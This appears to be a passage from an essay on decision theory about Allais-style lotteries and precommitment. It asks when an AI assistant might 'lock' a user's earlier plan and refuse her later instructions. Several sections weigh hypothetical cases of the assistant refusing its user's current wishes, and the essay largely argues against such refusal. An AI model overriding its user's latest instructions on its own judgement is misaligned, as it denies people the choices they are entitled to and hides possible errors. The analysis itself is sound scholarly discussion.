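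Jaffray hopes that a person's present and future selves can cooperate. Unlike players in a game, who can bluff and betray each other, they share a mind and can't hide their intentions. In the Allais tree, his system of vetoes would allow the plan to take the million only if the woman agreed before the draw to tolerate a loss of at least 0.65 units. As Jaffray acknowledges, the "later self" who agrees to this is only the part of her present mind that looks after her future interests. Once she learns that one of tickets 1–11 has come up, she may not accept the agreement.

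Heimer and colleagues tried to use evidence to decide whether a person's earlier plan or later choices should count. They accept that both could reflect psychological biases, so they looked for a preference that stayed the same when the question was reworded. After the first bet, they asked 160 people for the most they would be willing to lose or gain in total, including what they had already won or lost. With this wording, people set gain limits nearly three times as large as their loss limits, much as they had when planning in advance. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the plans are the better guide to welfare.

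This suggests that a reminder would work better if the assistant asked about the total result instead of just repeating the limit. It is weaker evidence that the plans are right, because the new question is close to the one people answer when they set limits, and similar questions tend to get similar answers. In the Allais tree, the assistant would match the original question by asking the REU maximiser to evaluate the whole lottery again, including the tickets that didn't come up. She would say that she prefers the million, but Machina and Gustafsson dispute whether those tickets should still matter.

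A lock also seems more attractive when it protects a safe choice. The weighted-linear chooser described earlier plans to gamble in Allais's second problem, but once one of tickets 1–11 comes up, she wants the certain million. If earlier plans were always binding, the assistant would have to refuse her the million and make her gamble. Few people would want that, which suggests that people favor locks partly because they approve of caution, not just because they respect plans.

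### When to release her

She chose the lock for the case where one of tickets 1–11 comes up, so learning that one has come up can't by itself justify releasing her. A release can be justified if she learns something else, such as that the gamble's odds are better than she was told or that she needs an operation costing $2 million, or if she misunderstood the plan when she made it. The assistant could ask her beforehand to list the developments her plan allows for, and release her if something else happens.

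The decision is harder if she says her attitude to risk has changed. The assistant could ask which option she would now choose if the whole lottery were starting again. If she still prefers A to B, her attitude is the same and only her position in the tree has changed. If she now prefers B, perhaps because Savage's argument has convinced her, the plan no longer reflects how she weighs risk and the assistant should release her from it. She could lie to get out of the lock, but it would be worse for the assistant to treat every change of mind as a lie.

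The longer a plan runs, the more often such changes will occur. Carrera and colleagues prove that when people are even moderately uncertain about the future, few should want commitments like those in the gym study, because flexibility is valuable. A commitment that lasts until this evening's draw is therefore easier to justify than one that controls retirement savings for thirty years.

### What a refusal costs

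An assistant that can refuse its user's instructions may also refuse when it has made a mistake. It may have recorded the wrong plan or failed to recognise a good reason for release, and her new instruction may be the only sign that something is wrong. If there were a 0.5% chance that a fault in the lock would leave her with nothing, the locked plan would be worth r(0.995), or 0.990025, slightly less than the 0.9901 she would get without the lock.

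Refusals could also give her reason to keep her plans to herself, since any plan she mentioned might later bind her. The assistant would then know less about what she wants. It should therefore treat a plan as binding only if she has expressly asked it to, knowing how long the commitment lasts and what would release her from it. Otherwise it can remind her of the plan but should follow her latest instruction.

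Even if she consents to it, the assistant usually doesn't need the power to refuse her. Before the draw, it could ask the lottery's organisers to enter her for the million on terms that allow no changes. If she later asks to gamble, the assistant can truthfully say that the option is gone and still follow all her other instructions. The commitment would then depend on a contract she could read before agreeing to it, rather than on the assistant's judgement about which of her wishes to obey. An investor's assistant could similarly arrange a loss limit that the broker won't move.
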